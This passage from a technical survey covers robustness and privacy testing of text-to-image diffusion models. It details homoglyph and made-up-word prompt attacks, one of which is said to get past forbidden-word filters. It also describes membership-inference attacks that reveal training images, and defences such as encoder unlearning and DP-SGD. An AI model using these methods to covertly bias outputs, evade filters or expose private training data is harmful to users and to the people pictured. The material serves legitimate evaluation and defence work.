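Replacing a character in a prompt with a homoglyph, a character that looks the same or nearly the same, changes the model's input but generally not the picture a reader expects. If a Greek omicron replaces a Latin "o", for example, the reader sees the same words, but the text encoder receives a different character code. Struppek and colleagues used homoglyphs to test DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their tests required only black-box access.

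In their demonstrations, the researchers replaced one letter in a word that hardly affects the meaning, such as an article or preposition. For "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 normally drew cities in various styles. When they replaced the "A" with a Greek capital alpha, it drew Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens. When they used the Scandinavian letter Å, which an attentive reader could spot, it drew cities by the water. When they replaced the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic lookalike, nearly all the pictures showed faces, clothing and jewelry stereotypical of the matching culture.

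The measurements tested the effect of adding a character to the prompt, whereas the demonstrations replaced one. The group wrote three sets of ten prompts, one set each on people, buildings, and miscellaneous subjects such as food, clothing and religion. Each prompt has a slot for the added character, marked by # in "A small # town". For Stable Diffusion, they generated ten pictures with the slot empty and ten with the homoglyph in it, using the same seeds for both.

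An OpenCLIP model then compared each picture with a version of the prompt that names the expected culture, such as "A small Greek town". The group chose this judge because its developers had trained it on other data than the encoder under test. The score, which they call Relative Bias, is the average relative rise in similarity:

$$\text{Relative Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\tilde{s}_i}{s_i}-1\right)$$

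For each of the $N$ pairs of pictures, $s_i$ is the CLIP similarity of the picture made without the homoglyph to the prompt that names the culture, and $\tilde{s}_i$ is the same similarity for the picture made with it. In an invented example, the picture of a town made without the homoglyph has a similarity of 0.20 to "A small Greek town", and the picture made with it has 0.26. The Relative Bias for this pair is $0.26/0.20-1$, or 30 percent.

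A Relative Bias of 30 percent is a proportional rise in similarity, not the share of pictures that show a stereotype. It depends on the starting similarity, so a rise of 0.06 counts as 30 percent from 0.20 but 60 percent from 0.10. The score measures only similarity to the culture that the testers expected, so it may be zero or negative if a homoglyph spoils the picture in some other way.

The table lists the image results alongside those from a separate test of the text encoder. The group adapted this test from a method for finding bias in word embeddings. It measures how much closer the characters of a script are to words for its culture ("Athens", "Greek") than to words for Western culture. An effect size of 1 means that the two groups of words differ by one standard deviation in their association with the characters.

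| Script | Effect on pictures, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Effect size, CLIP's encoder | Effect size, multilingual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | Mainly buildings | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | Weaker than the others, but noticeable | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | All three sets of prompts | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | Strong for people, marked elsewhere | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | Strong for people, marked elsewhere | 1.07 | 0.40 |

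All five effects were statistically significant in CLIP's encoder, but none was significant in the multilingual encoder, which was trained on text in a hundred languages. Cyrillic had the largest effect in CLIP's encoder but the smallest on the generated images, so an assessor who measured only the encoder would have ranked the scripts wrongly.

Other models gave partly different results. In Stable Diffusion v2.1, the effects were generally smaller, and those of the Cyrillic and African characters almost vanished, but the Korean effect seemed stronger. DALL-E 2 behaved similarly overall, but its results varied much more because the testers couldn't fix its random seed. An "o" with a dot below, which is used in both Vietnamese and an alphabet for African languages, led to Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 and African ones in Stable Diffusion.

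Struppek and colleagues attribute the effect to the text encoder. Their statistical test shows only an association, but two further experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, they computed the difference between the embeddings of a non-Latin character and a Latin one and added it to the embedding of an English prompt. The images took on features of the culture associated with the non-Latin character, even though the prompt did not contain it. In the second, they changed only Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which removed nearly all of the effect.

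That change is also the proposed repair, called homoglyph unlearning. It starts with two copies of the encoder. One copy, $E$, stays fixed and acts as the teacher, and training adjusts the other, $E_{inv}$, to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}S_c\big(E(z),E_{inv}(z)\big)-\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{z'\in B_h}S_c\big(E(z'),E_{inv}(z'\oplus h)\big)$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts $z$ close to their original values. The second takes a prompt $z'$, replaces one Latin letter with the homoglyph $h$ (written $z'\oplus h$), and trains the new encoder to give the result the same embedding that the teacher gives the clean prompt. $S_c$ is the cosine similarity, $B$ and $B_h$ are batches of 128 prompts, and $H$ is the set of homoglyphs. Training for 500 steps removed almost all the Relative Bias, though a little remained for some characters, such as the African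 one. Image quality barely declined, with FID rising from 17.05 to 17.22.

The group trained and tested this repair on the same five homoglyphs. Unicode, the standard that assigns character codes, had 149,186 characters in 161 scripts at the time, so the result is weak evidence that the repair works on other homoglyphs. Results from the multilingual encoder suggest that training the encoder on many languages from the start might be a broader remedy, but the group tested that encoder only on embeddings, not on images.

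An experiment in the paper's appendix resembles the classifier attack more closely. When the group replaced the "B" in "Ben" with a Cyrillic letter, DALL-E 2 drew rainy places for "Big Ben in the rain" but no Big Ben. To keep New York out of the images, they had to change a letter in each word. They report that they could hide any object they tried. This test is the easier one to score, because a judge only has to decide whether the tower is there.

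### Made-up words and attacks on the encoder alone

Raphaël Millière (2022) used made-up words to write prompts that look like nonsense but still produce a definite subject, whereas a homoglyph changes the image without visibly changing the prompt. He joined fragments of words from different languages, or coined words that look like real ones. This can work because the text encoder splits an unfamiliar word into fragments in its vocabulary. Struppek and colleagues point out that people would probably notice such words quickly, so they are a poor way to deceive a user. The greater concern is that they could get past filters that look for forbidden words.

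Liu's group turned the same idea into an automatic search. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the method looks for a prompt that produces an image resembling a chosen target, but whose wording differs from the obvious description by at least a set amount. The classifier attack instead keeps the change to the input below a limit, so success rates for the two kinds of attack measure different things.

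Most later attacks do keep the change small, and several avoid generating pictures during the search. Zhuang's group looked for an altered prompt $x'$ whose embedding has the lowest cosine similarity to that of the original, $\cos(\tau(x),\tau(x'))$, where $\tau$ is the text encoder. The attacker needs only the encoder, and one pass through it takes far less compute than generating a picture. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models (2025)* cites evidence that changing five characters can substantially alter what Stable Diffusion draws. But a changed embedding doesn't guarantee a changed picture, as the Cyrillic results show, so the tester still has to generate pictures at the end.

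Shahariar's group, also in the survey, found that nouns, proper nouns and adjectives were the most vulnerable to attack, while attacks on verbs, adverbs and numerals mostly failed. A test that alters random words will therefore show less vulnerability than one that concentrates on nouns.

SAGE, from a second group led by an author named Liu, brings back the sign step of the classifier attack. It adds a token to the prompt and moves the token's embedding in the direction that makes a separate image classifier miss the main object. It also searches for small changes to the random noise from which the picture starts. A customer who can only type prompts can't make either change directly, so SAGE is better suited to a developer who has the weights and wants to find where the model fails.

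### Estimating how often typing errors matter

ProTIP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, whose first author also led the survey, estimates how often ordinary typing errors spoil a picture and attaches a statistical guarantee to the estimate. For a prompt $x$, its score is the probability that a random slip leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged:

$$R(x)=\sum_{x':\,s(T(x),T(x'))\ge\gamma} I\big[P(Y\mid x)=P(Y\mid x')\big]\,\Pr(x')$$

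$\Pr(x')$ is the chance of each slip, $I$ is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is CLIP's text encoder. A slip counts only if its embedding has a similarity $s$ of at least $\gamma$ to the original's. This threshold is meant to exclude slips that change the meaning.

The experimenters took captions from a large photograph collection and altered 10 percent of the words by inserting, deleting, substituting or swapping letters, or by imitating mistyped keys. They generated pictures from each altered prompt and computed their CLIP similarity to the original caption. They then tested statistically whether these scores were lower than those of pictures from the clean prompt. The test runs in up to five stages and stops early if the result is clear, which saves much of the computation needed to generate pictures. For one prompt on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 53 of 400 altered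 versions made a significant difference. The test settled 246 of the other 347 at the first stage.

Because nobody can try every possible slip, ProTIP reports a lower bound. After $n$ altered prompts it subtracts a margin from the observed share of harmless ones:

$$m(\sigma,n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\log(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\frac{1}{1.8}\log(24/\sigma)}{n}}$$

The true score should lie within this margin of the observed share with probability at least $1-\sigma$, however long the tester continues. A prompt passes when the lower bound reaches a target, which was 0.8 in the experiments.

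Anyone who adopts the method should recompute the margin. Inequalities of this kind normally use natural logarithms, which give a margin of 0.24 for 100 altered prompts at 95 percent confidence. Even if all 100 were harmless, the lower bound would be 0.76 and the prompt couldn't pass. Yet Zhang and colleagues report a pass after 70 to 100 altered prompts. Base-10 logarithms would give 0.16 and fit the reported numbers, but the guarantee would then probably be weaker than stated.

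The comparisons between models and defenses depend less on this detail. Typing errors affected version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion less than version 1.4, and altering 20 percent of the words did more damage than altering 10 percent. Spell-checking the prompt before generating the image raised the score. Of three spell-checkers, Autocorrect did best over 36 prompts.

ProTIP uses CLIP twice, and each use can miss a kind of failure. First, it may discard a typing error that moves the text embedding far from the original, treating it as a change of meaning. Zhuang's attack looks for exactly these changes. Second, it compares the pictures only with the original caption. If a homoglyph changes the ethnicity of every actress, the pictures still fit "A photo of an actress", and the test may find nothing wrong. A pass means that common typing errors seldom make the pictures fit this one caption less well,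 but it gives no assurance against deliberate attacks.

### Newer text encoders and image editors

Text encoders have changed since the homoglyph study. According to *Tuning Just Enough (2026)*, early versions of Stable Diffusion use one encoder, SDXL and FLUX use two, Stable Diffusion 3 uses three and HiDream-I1 uses four. The encoders in newer models include large language models such as T5-XXL, which learned from text alone. A larger encoder might cope better with a stray character, or a second encoder might correct the first.

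Tests on CLIP text encoders give little support to the hope that larger encoders better resist small changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used three of these encoders, of increasing size, to sort news articles by topic and let an attacker change one character. Accuracy fell from 74.4 to 44.7 percent for the smallest, from 71.1 to 37.6 percent for the next, and from 67.3 to 35.8 percent for the largest. They also attacked both of SDXL's text encoders at once. When they changed two characters, two of the first five captions in their test collection produced completely different pictures. Five captions are too few to estimate a rate, but average CLIP scores also fell over the larger test.

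They also built a replacement encoder. As in homoglyph unlearning, training teaches it to give an altered caption the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. The earlier method used a fixed list of changes, while this one searches for a damaging change each time. It tries 50 positions in the caption, keeps the most sensitive, and then tries 50 characters there. For the smallest encoder, this raised accuracy under attack in the news test from 44.7 to 60.1 percent, and SDXL's pictures stayed closer to their captions. The rule against creating new English words was important in training because, without it, the encoder also learned to ignore real differences in meaning, and CLIP's accuracy on clean photographs fell from 74.7 to 65.5 percent.

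*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reports less worrying results for newer systems, including FLUX-1.1-Pro. Its tests altered image descriptions in various ways and compared CLIP scores before and after. Most models scored slightly lower after the changes, and a few scored about the same or higher. This doesn't contradict the results on SDXL, because these tests applied general disturbances while Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for the most damaging character, and a model that handles nearly all typing errors can still fail on one that an attacker chooses.

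There is much less evidence on the effects of deliberately chosen input changes for generators that rely on T5 or another language model. Results for the multilingual encoder in the homoglyph study suggest that broader training on text helps, while results for the three CLIP encoders suggest that size alone doesn't. An assessor should therefore repeat the character tests on the system being assessed rather than assume that a newer encoder has solved the problem.

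Image-editing models take a picture as well as an instruction, so an attacker can again use the original gradient attack, changing the pixels within a limit $\varepsilon$ that has the same clear meaning as for a classifier. Artists who alter their work to hinder such models use this method. The output is still a picture, so the tester still needs a judge. An attacker may also be able to change both inputs together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who hardened CLIP's image and text encoders separately, warn that attacks on both at once might still succeed, but they didn't test any. Good results from separate tests of the picture and the instruction are therefore not enough to show that an editor is robust.

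### Whether an odd picture is a security failure

An unusual prompt may reasonably produce an unusual image. A user who types a Greek letter and gets a Greek town has not been attacked, and may even be pleased. Struppek and colleagues leave open whether this behavior is a bug or a feature. The models they tested favor Western, and especially American, scenes by default, and users can shift that by including a character from their own script.

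In reply to the objection, Struppek and colleagues note that a third party could alter the prompt. Many users copy prompts from collections or let a tool improve their wording. Whoever supplies the prompt or tool could put homoglyphs into unimportant words, and the user would see nothing unusual. They imagine altered prompts that make the model always show farm workers with dark skin, or show only Asian faces in obscene pictures. They also suggest that a malicious browser plugin could swap letters in every prompt, so that a commercial service seems unable to draw what its customers ask for. These scenarios are hypothetical.

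The reply is convincing only in some of these cases. A plugin that changes the text after the user presses the button doesn't need homoglyphs, since it could add plain words that the user would never see. The hidden character matters when the user reads the prompt before sending it, as with a copied prompt or a tool that displays its suggestion. According to Struppek and colleagues, the effect also weakens in long prompts, and explicit details such as hair color can suppress it. Prompt tools often produce long, detailed text, so the assessor should test prompts of the length the tool produces.

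When a service's users write their own short prompts, sensitivity to odd characters is mainly a quality problem, but it becomes a security problem when someone else's text reaches the model under a user's name. The operator can then check the character codes when the prompt enters the system. Blocking everything outside the Latin alphabet would stop homoglyphs from other scripts, but it would also prevent people from writing names and places in their own script. Flagging words that mix two scripts is less restrictive and would catch the altered "Ben". It would miss the Greek alpha in "A city in bright sunshine" because that word is a single letter, so the check also has to compare each word with the rest of the prompt.

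## Testing whether a given image was in the training data

Shokri and colleagues used a classifier's confidence scores to test whether a given example was in its training data. An image generator doesn't give a confidence score for an image, so the tester has to measure something else. How well the test appears to work depends heavily on that measurement and on the images chosen for comparison.

### Loss thresholds and likelihood ratios

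The simplest test uses the loss, which training pushes down for every image in the collection. The tester computes the loss of the image $x$ under the model $f$ and reports "member" if it falls below a threshold:

$$L(x;f)<\tau$$

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) credit this loss-threshold test to Yeom's group. Its weakness is that some images have lower loss than others, whether or not the model trained on them. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.010 on a photograph of plain blue sky that it never trained on, and 0.021 on a crowded market scene from its training data. A threshold of 0.015 would wrongly classify the sky as a training image and the market scene as new.

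The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini's group developed for classifiers, gives each image its own standard of comparison. The tester first trains a set of shadow models, which imitate the target, on random subsets of similar data. Some of the subsets contain $x$ and others don't. The tester then computes the loss of $x$ under every shadow model and sorts the results into two groups, "in" and "out". Each group gets its own bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Finally, the tester computes the loss $\ell^*$ of $x$ under the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

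$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell^*;\,\mu_{in},\sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell^*;\,\mu_{out},\sigma_{out}^2)}$$

A ratio above 1 suggests membership, and a cautious tester can require a much higher one. For the market scene, the "in" losses might average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the "out" losses 0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.003. A loss of 0.021 is then about five times as probable for a member as for a non-member. For the sky, shadow models trained on the photograph might average 0.008 and the others 0.0095, so a loss of 0.010 suggests a non-member even though it is lower than the market scene's 0.021.

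Nasr and colleagues judge such attacks by the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, usually 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Many papers also give the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. An attack can have a high AUC because it ranks members higher on average, yet identify few of them with confidence. In experiments by Do and Alabi (2026, *DIME*), one attack on an ImageNet model had an AUC of 0.87 but found only 1.9 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

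### Choosing the noise level for a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no single loss for a picture, because its error depends on the amount of noise in the picture and on the random draw of that noise, so the tester must choose a noise step. To find the best one, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images, so that about half of the models had trained on any given picture. They then computed the loss of every picture under every model at each of the 1,000 noise steps and ran LiRA on the results.

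The attack worked best between steps 50 and 300. Nasr and colleagues suspect that denoising is easy for any image when there is less noise and too hard when there is more, so that only the middle range distinguishes training images from other images. At step 100, the attack identified 71 percent of the training images at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The best comparable figure they cite for classifiers trained on the same data is under 20 percent.

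Nasr and colleagues strengthened the attack in two ways. They averaged the loss over 20 random draws of the noise, because the draw adds variation unrelated to membership. They also averaged over the picture and its mirror image, since the models had trained on both. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the two changes together raised the true positive rate from 7 to 44 percent.

These results don't prove that diffusion is inherently less private than classification. Nasr and colleagues note that developers often train diffusion models far longer than classifiers, which may explain part of the gap. They also found that as their models improved during training and FID fell, the true positive rate at 1 percent false positives rose from 7 percent to nearly 100. They conclude that stronger future models may be less private. But they followed the same models over time, so quality rose together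 with the number of times each picture had been used in training, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

The attack also didn't expose all pictures equally. The training images that were easiest to detect looked very unlike the rest of CIFAR-10, and the hardest all had an identical copy elsewhere in the dataset. If one copy is in the training half and the other is in the held-out half, the model has trained on the picture but not on the held-out file. A tester should decide beforehand whether to test for the picture or for a particular file, and a photographer usually wants to know about the picture.

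### Testing through the prompt box

LiRA needs the loss, which requires some access to the model's internals. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Text-to-image Generation Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2022) tried to test membership using only the model's output. Their attacker has a picture but not its original caption. The attacker uses the captioning program BLIP to generate a caption and submits it as a prompt to the target model, which returns one new picture.

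Wu and colleagues expected that if the original was in the training data, the new picture would have higher quality, resemble the original more closely, and fit the caption better. They based attacks on each expectation and one on all three together. For every attack, they trained a small classifier to separate members from non-members, using some pictures the attacker already knew to be in the training data. Some versions compared pixels, and others compared embeddings.

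The same method works on both a latent diffusion model and DALL-E mini, an autoregressive model, because it never uses the diffusion loss. Against the diffusion model, comparing generated and original images by their embeddings was 98 percent accurate, while comparing them by pixels was 71 percent accurate. Against DALL-E mini, the best attacks reached 99.9 percent. Even the weakest attack exceeded 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fewer denoising steps or less known training data made little difference to the best attacks.

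These figures are doubtful because the members and non-members came from different kinds of collections. For the diffusion model, the members were pictures of faces from its training data, LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. The non-members were pictures of faces from MS-COCO and Visual Genome, two collections made for research. A classifier that had only learned to tell web pictures from research photographs would also have scored well. The best versions gave the classifier the embedding of the original picture as well as that of the generated one, so it could have ignored the target model's output altogether.

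Wu and colleagues point out that the model's pictures were much closer to the originals for members (FID of about 10) than for non-members (FID of 19 to 20). A model that draws in the general style of LAION would also be expected to show this gap, and its pictures might have been just as close for LAION images it had never trained on. The experiment includes no such images, so it can't show whether the gap comes from membership or from style.

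### The CopyMark benchmark

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found two faults common in the earlier evaluations. The first is over-training, because experimenters often used small models trained hundreds of times on a small collection, whereas developers typically train a large text-to-image model on each picture once or twice. The second is a mismatch between members and non-members, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. By these criteria, the CIFAR-10 results of Nasr and colleagues have the first fault but not the second, since their members and non-members were random halves of one collection and so differed only by chance.

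The CopyMark benchmark has five set-ups. The first two repeat earlier practice, including its faults. The other three use models trained for one pass over their data.

| Set-up | Model | Members | Non-members | Training images | Passes | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Latent diffusion model | CelebA faces | FFHQ faces | 50,000 | 500 | Over-training and mismatch |
| (b) | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | MS-COCO | About 600 million | 1 | Mismatch |
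| (c) | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION | Another part of LAION | About 600 million | 1 | None |
| (d) | CommonCanvas-XL-C | CommonCatalog | MS-COCO | About 2.5 million | 1 | Mismatch, described as minor |
| (e) | Kohaku-XL-Epsilon | HakuBooru comics | HakuBooru comics | About 5.2 million | 1 | None |

Liang and You ran four attacks on these models. Three build on the loss. SecMI adds a step of noise, removes it again and measures how far the result is from the starting point. PIA replaces the random noise with noise that the model predicts for the image. PFAMI compares the loss of an image with the losses of cropped versions, on the theory that a training image stands out from its cropped versions. The fourth, GSA, needs the model's weights. It computes gradients, which measure how strongly the image would change the weights in further training, and passes them to a trained classifier.

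For each set-up, Liang and You used 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members to set the threshold or train the classifier, and another 2,500 of each for a blind test. Earlier papers had usually reported results on the same images they used to choose the threshold. Liang and You also added a control, an ordinary image classifier trained to separate members from non-members without access to the diffusion model. If the control succeeds, the two groups of images differ visibly, and an attack may succeed because of that difference.

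All figures in the table are percentages. For the three loss attacks, it shows the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where guessing would also score 1 percent. For GSA and the control, it shows the true and false positive rates in the blind test. The GSA figures are for the one of its two versions that computes fewer gradients.

| Set-up | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI | GSA, true / false | Control, true / false |
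|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 7.3 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 95.2 / 1.2 | 99.3 / 0.9 |
| (b) | 28.9 | 31.2 | 21.2 | 85.9 / 9.7 | 90.0 / 11.6 |
| (c) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 70.2 / 27.0 | 45.9 / 39.4 |
| (d) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 89.1 / 31.3 | 88.0 / 15.6 |
| (e) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 56.7 / 41.9 | 42.0 / 30.6 |

The comparison of (b) with (c) is the most informative, because both use the same model and the same source of members, and only the non-members differ. SecMI falls from 28.9 percent to 1.3 percent, and PIA from 31.2 percent to 1.3 percent. Nearly all of their apparent success on Stable Diffusion came from the difference between LAION and MS-COCO. The control separated those two collections better than any of the attacks did.

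Liang and You suggest that the loss attacks fail because one pass over the data lowers a training image's loss very little, and the random noise can make the loss vary by more than that. Averaging over many noise draws helped on CIFAR-10, but it can only make an existing difference easier to detect.

The results for GSA are less clear. In set-up (c) it flagged 70 percent of members and 27 percent of non-members, well ahead of the control, so it probably detected membership to some extent. That false positive rate is far too high to support an accusation, but the benchmark doesn't show how low it could go, because Liang and You used GSA's classifier with a fixed cut-off and only yes-or-no answers. A tester who kept the classifier's confidence scores could have flagged only the clearest cases. In set-up (e), the cleanest of the five because members and non-members come from one numbered collection,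 GSA did little better than guessing.

Set-up (d) deserves less trust than Liang and You give it. Their own control identified 88 percent of the members with 16 percent false positives. They still call the mismatch between members and non-members minor, because a simple division of CLIP embeddings hardly separated the two groups. GSA's high score in this set-up is therefore weak evidence that it detects membership.

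CopyMark also leaves out LiRA, the strongest attack on CIFAR-10. Nasr and colleagues estimate that training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so most testers can't afford the set of shadow models LiRA needs. The benchmark therefore shows that several affordable attacks fail on large models trained for a single pass over their data, but it doesn't show that such models retain nothing about individual images.

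### Attacks and defenses published in 2026

*Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small defect in diffusion model training. The last noise step doesn't completely remove the picture. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ that multiplies the picture is still 0.068 at that step. The network can learn to use this remnant, so the noise from which generation starts may carry some information about a training image.

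The attacker runs a public model's denoising process backwards to turn the suspect image into a noise pattern that still carries its content. The attacker then gives this pattern and the image's caption to the target model and measures how far the output is from the original. The distance should be smaller if the image was in the training data. The attack doesn't need the target model's weights or any shadow models, but the attacker must be able to supply the starting noise. Common programming libraries allow this, but a website with only a prompt box doesn't.

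Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four small collections and split each at random into members and non-members, which avoids CopyMark's second fault. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the attack found 21.8 percent of members on MS-COCO and 14 percent on a set of Pokémon pictures. The Pokémon figure is imprecise because 1 percent of the set's 417 non-members is only four pictures. When BLIP generated the captions, the MS-COCO figure dropped to 5.6 percent.

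The test models are still over-trained. They learned from between 416 and 2,500 pictures, and an accompanying analysis covers fine-tuning runs of 50 to 300 passes. An artist can't use these results to determine whether Stable Diffusion itself trained on a painting. But the results do suit the case Lian and colleagues had in mind, in which someone fine-tunes a public model on a small private collection. The clinic with photographs of patients' skin would normally train with many passes over few pictures, so an over-trained test model is realistic there.

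Do and Alabi approach the problem from theory. For a finite training set, the output of the best possible denoiser can be worked out exactly. Given a noisy picture, it returns a weighted average of the training images, with the nearest ones counting most. If the noisy picture comes from a training image with few close neighbors, the average is almost that image itself. Earlier attacks in effect measure how far the average is from the suspect picture. But a picture outside the training set can also lie close to the average if it sits in the middle of many similar training images. Do and Alabi's attack, DIME, therefore combines this distance with an estimate of how widely the contributing images are spread.

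On a CIFAR-10 model, DIME identified 50.8 percent of the training images at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method tested. This took 31 runs of the network; with two, it identified 30.9 percent. The tests used one half of the images to choose all settings and the other half to measure the results, as Liang and You recommend. The attacker has to submit noisy images and read the network's noise predictions, which an ordinary image service doesn't reveal.

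DIME's experiments only partly avoid the two faults. The CIFAR-10 model comes from SecMI, whose set-up Liang and You list as over-trained. The smaller datasets are split at random, but the ImageNet test takes its non-members from ImageNetV2, a separate dataset, so differences between the datasets may have made members easier to identify. The theory may well carry over to large text-to-image models, but the experiments don't test this, since none of the five models generates images from text.

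The same paper measures a defense called DP-SGD, which limits how much any one picture can change the weights and adds noise to each update. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number $\varepsilon$, with smaller values for stricter privacy, and on a small allowance $\delta$. For any attack whatsoever,

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At 1 percent false positives and a negligible $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 caps the true positive rate at 2.7 percent. An $\varepsilon$ of 4 caps it at 55 percent, and with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 the bound exceeds 100 percent and promises nothing.

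Do and Alabi trained models on 1,000 celebrity portraits for 500 passes with each of these values. Without the defense, DIME found 22.4 percent of members. With it, none of the five attacks they tried found more than 1.8 percent, even at an $\varepsilon$ of 10. They over-trained the models on purpose, so this is a demanding test. Still, at the looser settings, the evidence of protection is only that these five attacks failed. An assessor should ask which $\varepsilon$ a developer used before accepting "differentially private" as an answer.

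DP-SGD protects privacy but, according to Guo, Han and Wu (2026) in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, it makes the images from diffusion models substantially worse and training require much more computation. Their alternative divides the training images into ten groups. In a short trial run, it records how fast the loss of each group falls at each noise step, and treats a fast fall as a sign of memorization. In the main training, it leaves out about three of the ten groups at each noise step, mostly those whose loss fell fastest. The model still learns to remove noise at every level, but from fewer images at each.

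Guo and colleagues report that their defense balanced privacy and picture quality better than DP-SGD and other defenses did on small collections that they split at random. These models again have the first fault. Their result closest to current practice is for Stable Diffusion 3 fine-tuned on MS-COCO pictures. SecMI was already close to chance there, with an AUC of 0.519 before the defense and 0.516 after it. The defense lowered the AUC of GSA from 0.682 to 0.653.

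Lian and colleagues found that the same SecMI attack had an AUC of 0.89 on an older version of Stable Diffusion, also fine-tuned on MS-COCO. The two studies used different models, images and training, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Their conflicting results are a good reason to test the actual model after fine-tuning rather than rely on a published AUC.

Such a test is practical for the clinic. Its developers can set aside a random group of patients before fine-tuning, train several copies of the model on different subsets of the rest, and run LiRA. They should split by patient rather than by photograph, because a model trained on one picture of a patient may respond to a held-out picture of the same patient as if it had been in the training data. Do and Alabi took this precaution with their celebrity portraits, keeping all pictures of one person on the same side of the split.

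### How many flags are correct

Even with a false positive rate of 1 percent, most of a test's flags may be wrong if few of the tested images were in the training data. Suppose someone tests one million images, of which 1,000 were in the training data, with the rates that Nasr and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The test correctly flags 71 percent of the training images, or 710 images. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 others, or 9,990 images. Only 710 of the 10,700 flags are correct, or about 7 percent.

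At the improved attack's true-positive rate of 44 percent and false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test would flag 440 members and 999 non-members, so about 31 percent of its flags would be correct. The stricter threshold finds fewer members, but a larger share of its flags are correct.

How much a flag proves therefore depends on what the tester knew beforehand:

$$\text{odds after a flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

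In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and a flag multiplies them by 71. If other evidence had already put the probability of membership at 50 percent, the same flag would raise it to almost 99 percent. With GSA's rates on Stable Diffusion in set-up (c), a flag multiplies the odds by only 2.6, which would raise a 50 percent probability to 72 percent.

If a test does not flag an image, the odds that the image was in the training data are multiplied by $(1-\text{TPR})/(1-\text{FPR})$. For SecMI in set-up (c), that is 0.987 divided by 0.99, so the odds barely change. Do and Alabi list checking deletion requests as one use of membership tests, but an operator who ran SecMI on a large model to check whether someone's picture had been removed would learn almost nothing from a negative result.

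### Membership tests in copyright cases

Artists have sued makers of image generators, including Stability AI and Google, over the use of their work in training. Liang and You advise against relying on a membership test to prove such use, for a technical and a legal reason, although these tests seem useful when a developer keeps the training data secret.

Their technical reason is that, in the benchmark's set-ups without a mismatch, the affordable tests either find almost no members of a large model's training set or wrongly flag a quarter or more of the non-members. An expert who presented such a test in court would also have to show its error rates on works like the plaintiff's, which requires comparable works that the developer certainly didn't use. An artist's unpublished pictures from the same years might serve, but photographs from a research collection wouldn't, for the reason shown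 by set-up (b).

The legal reason is that a plaintiff has to show substantial similarity between the defendant's work and original elements of the plaintiff's own, and a membership test gives only a yes or no, with no picture to compare. This account by Liang and You, who write as machine-learning researchers, covers only part of the dispute. It fits a complaint that the model's pictures copy the artist's. A near-copy produced by the model is better evidence for that complaint, and researchers have extracted such copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen. If the complaint is that the developer copied the works to train on them, membership is more directly relevant, though the test result would still have to be reliable.

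A signal that is weak in one image can become strong across many. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether someone has stolen a model. The owner keeps a secret set of training images. If a suspect model was derived from the owner's model, it should reconstruct these images better than comparable new ones. For each image, the test sets a threshold that an image outside the training data should pass only with a chosen probability, such as 1 percent, then counts how many images pass.

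If 1 percent of pictures pass by chance, about 50 out of 5,000 should pass, give or take 7. If 100 pass, the probability of a coincidence is far below the one-in-a-million limit set by Jiang and colleagues, even though each picture alone is very weak evidence. They also require the suspect model to differ clearly from independent reference models, in case the secret set happens to consist of easy pictures.

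Jiang and colleagues mention a related method, CDI, which combines membership signals in this way to show that a model used someone's data. A photo agency or a productive illustrator might have enough works for it. The objections raised in CopyMark would still apply. Jiang and colleagues test their own method on models trained from scratch, including on CIFAR-10, and on fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. It is therefore unclear how much signal would be left to combine after a single pass through hundreds of millions of pictures. They calibrate the thresholds on separate images from the same field, which can be public data. If those images differ in style from the secret set, the count can rise for reasons unrelated to training, and more pictures would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Their verifier also has full access to the weights of both models, which an artist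 suing the operator of a closed service would first have to obtain.

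## Testing whether the model reproduces its training images

A membership test starts from an image the tester already has, whereas an extraction test tries to obtain a training image from the model. A successful extraction needs little statistical argument, because anyone can compare the generated picture with the training photograph.

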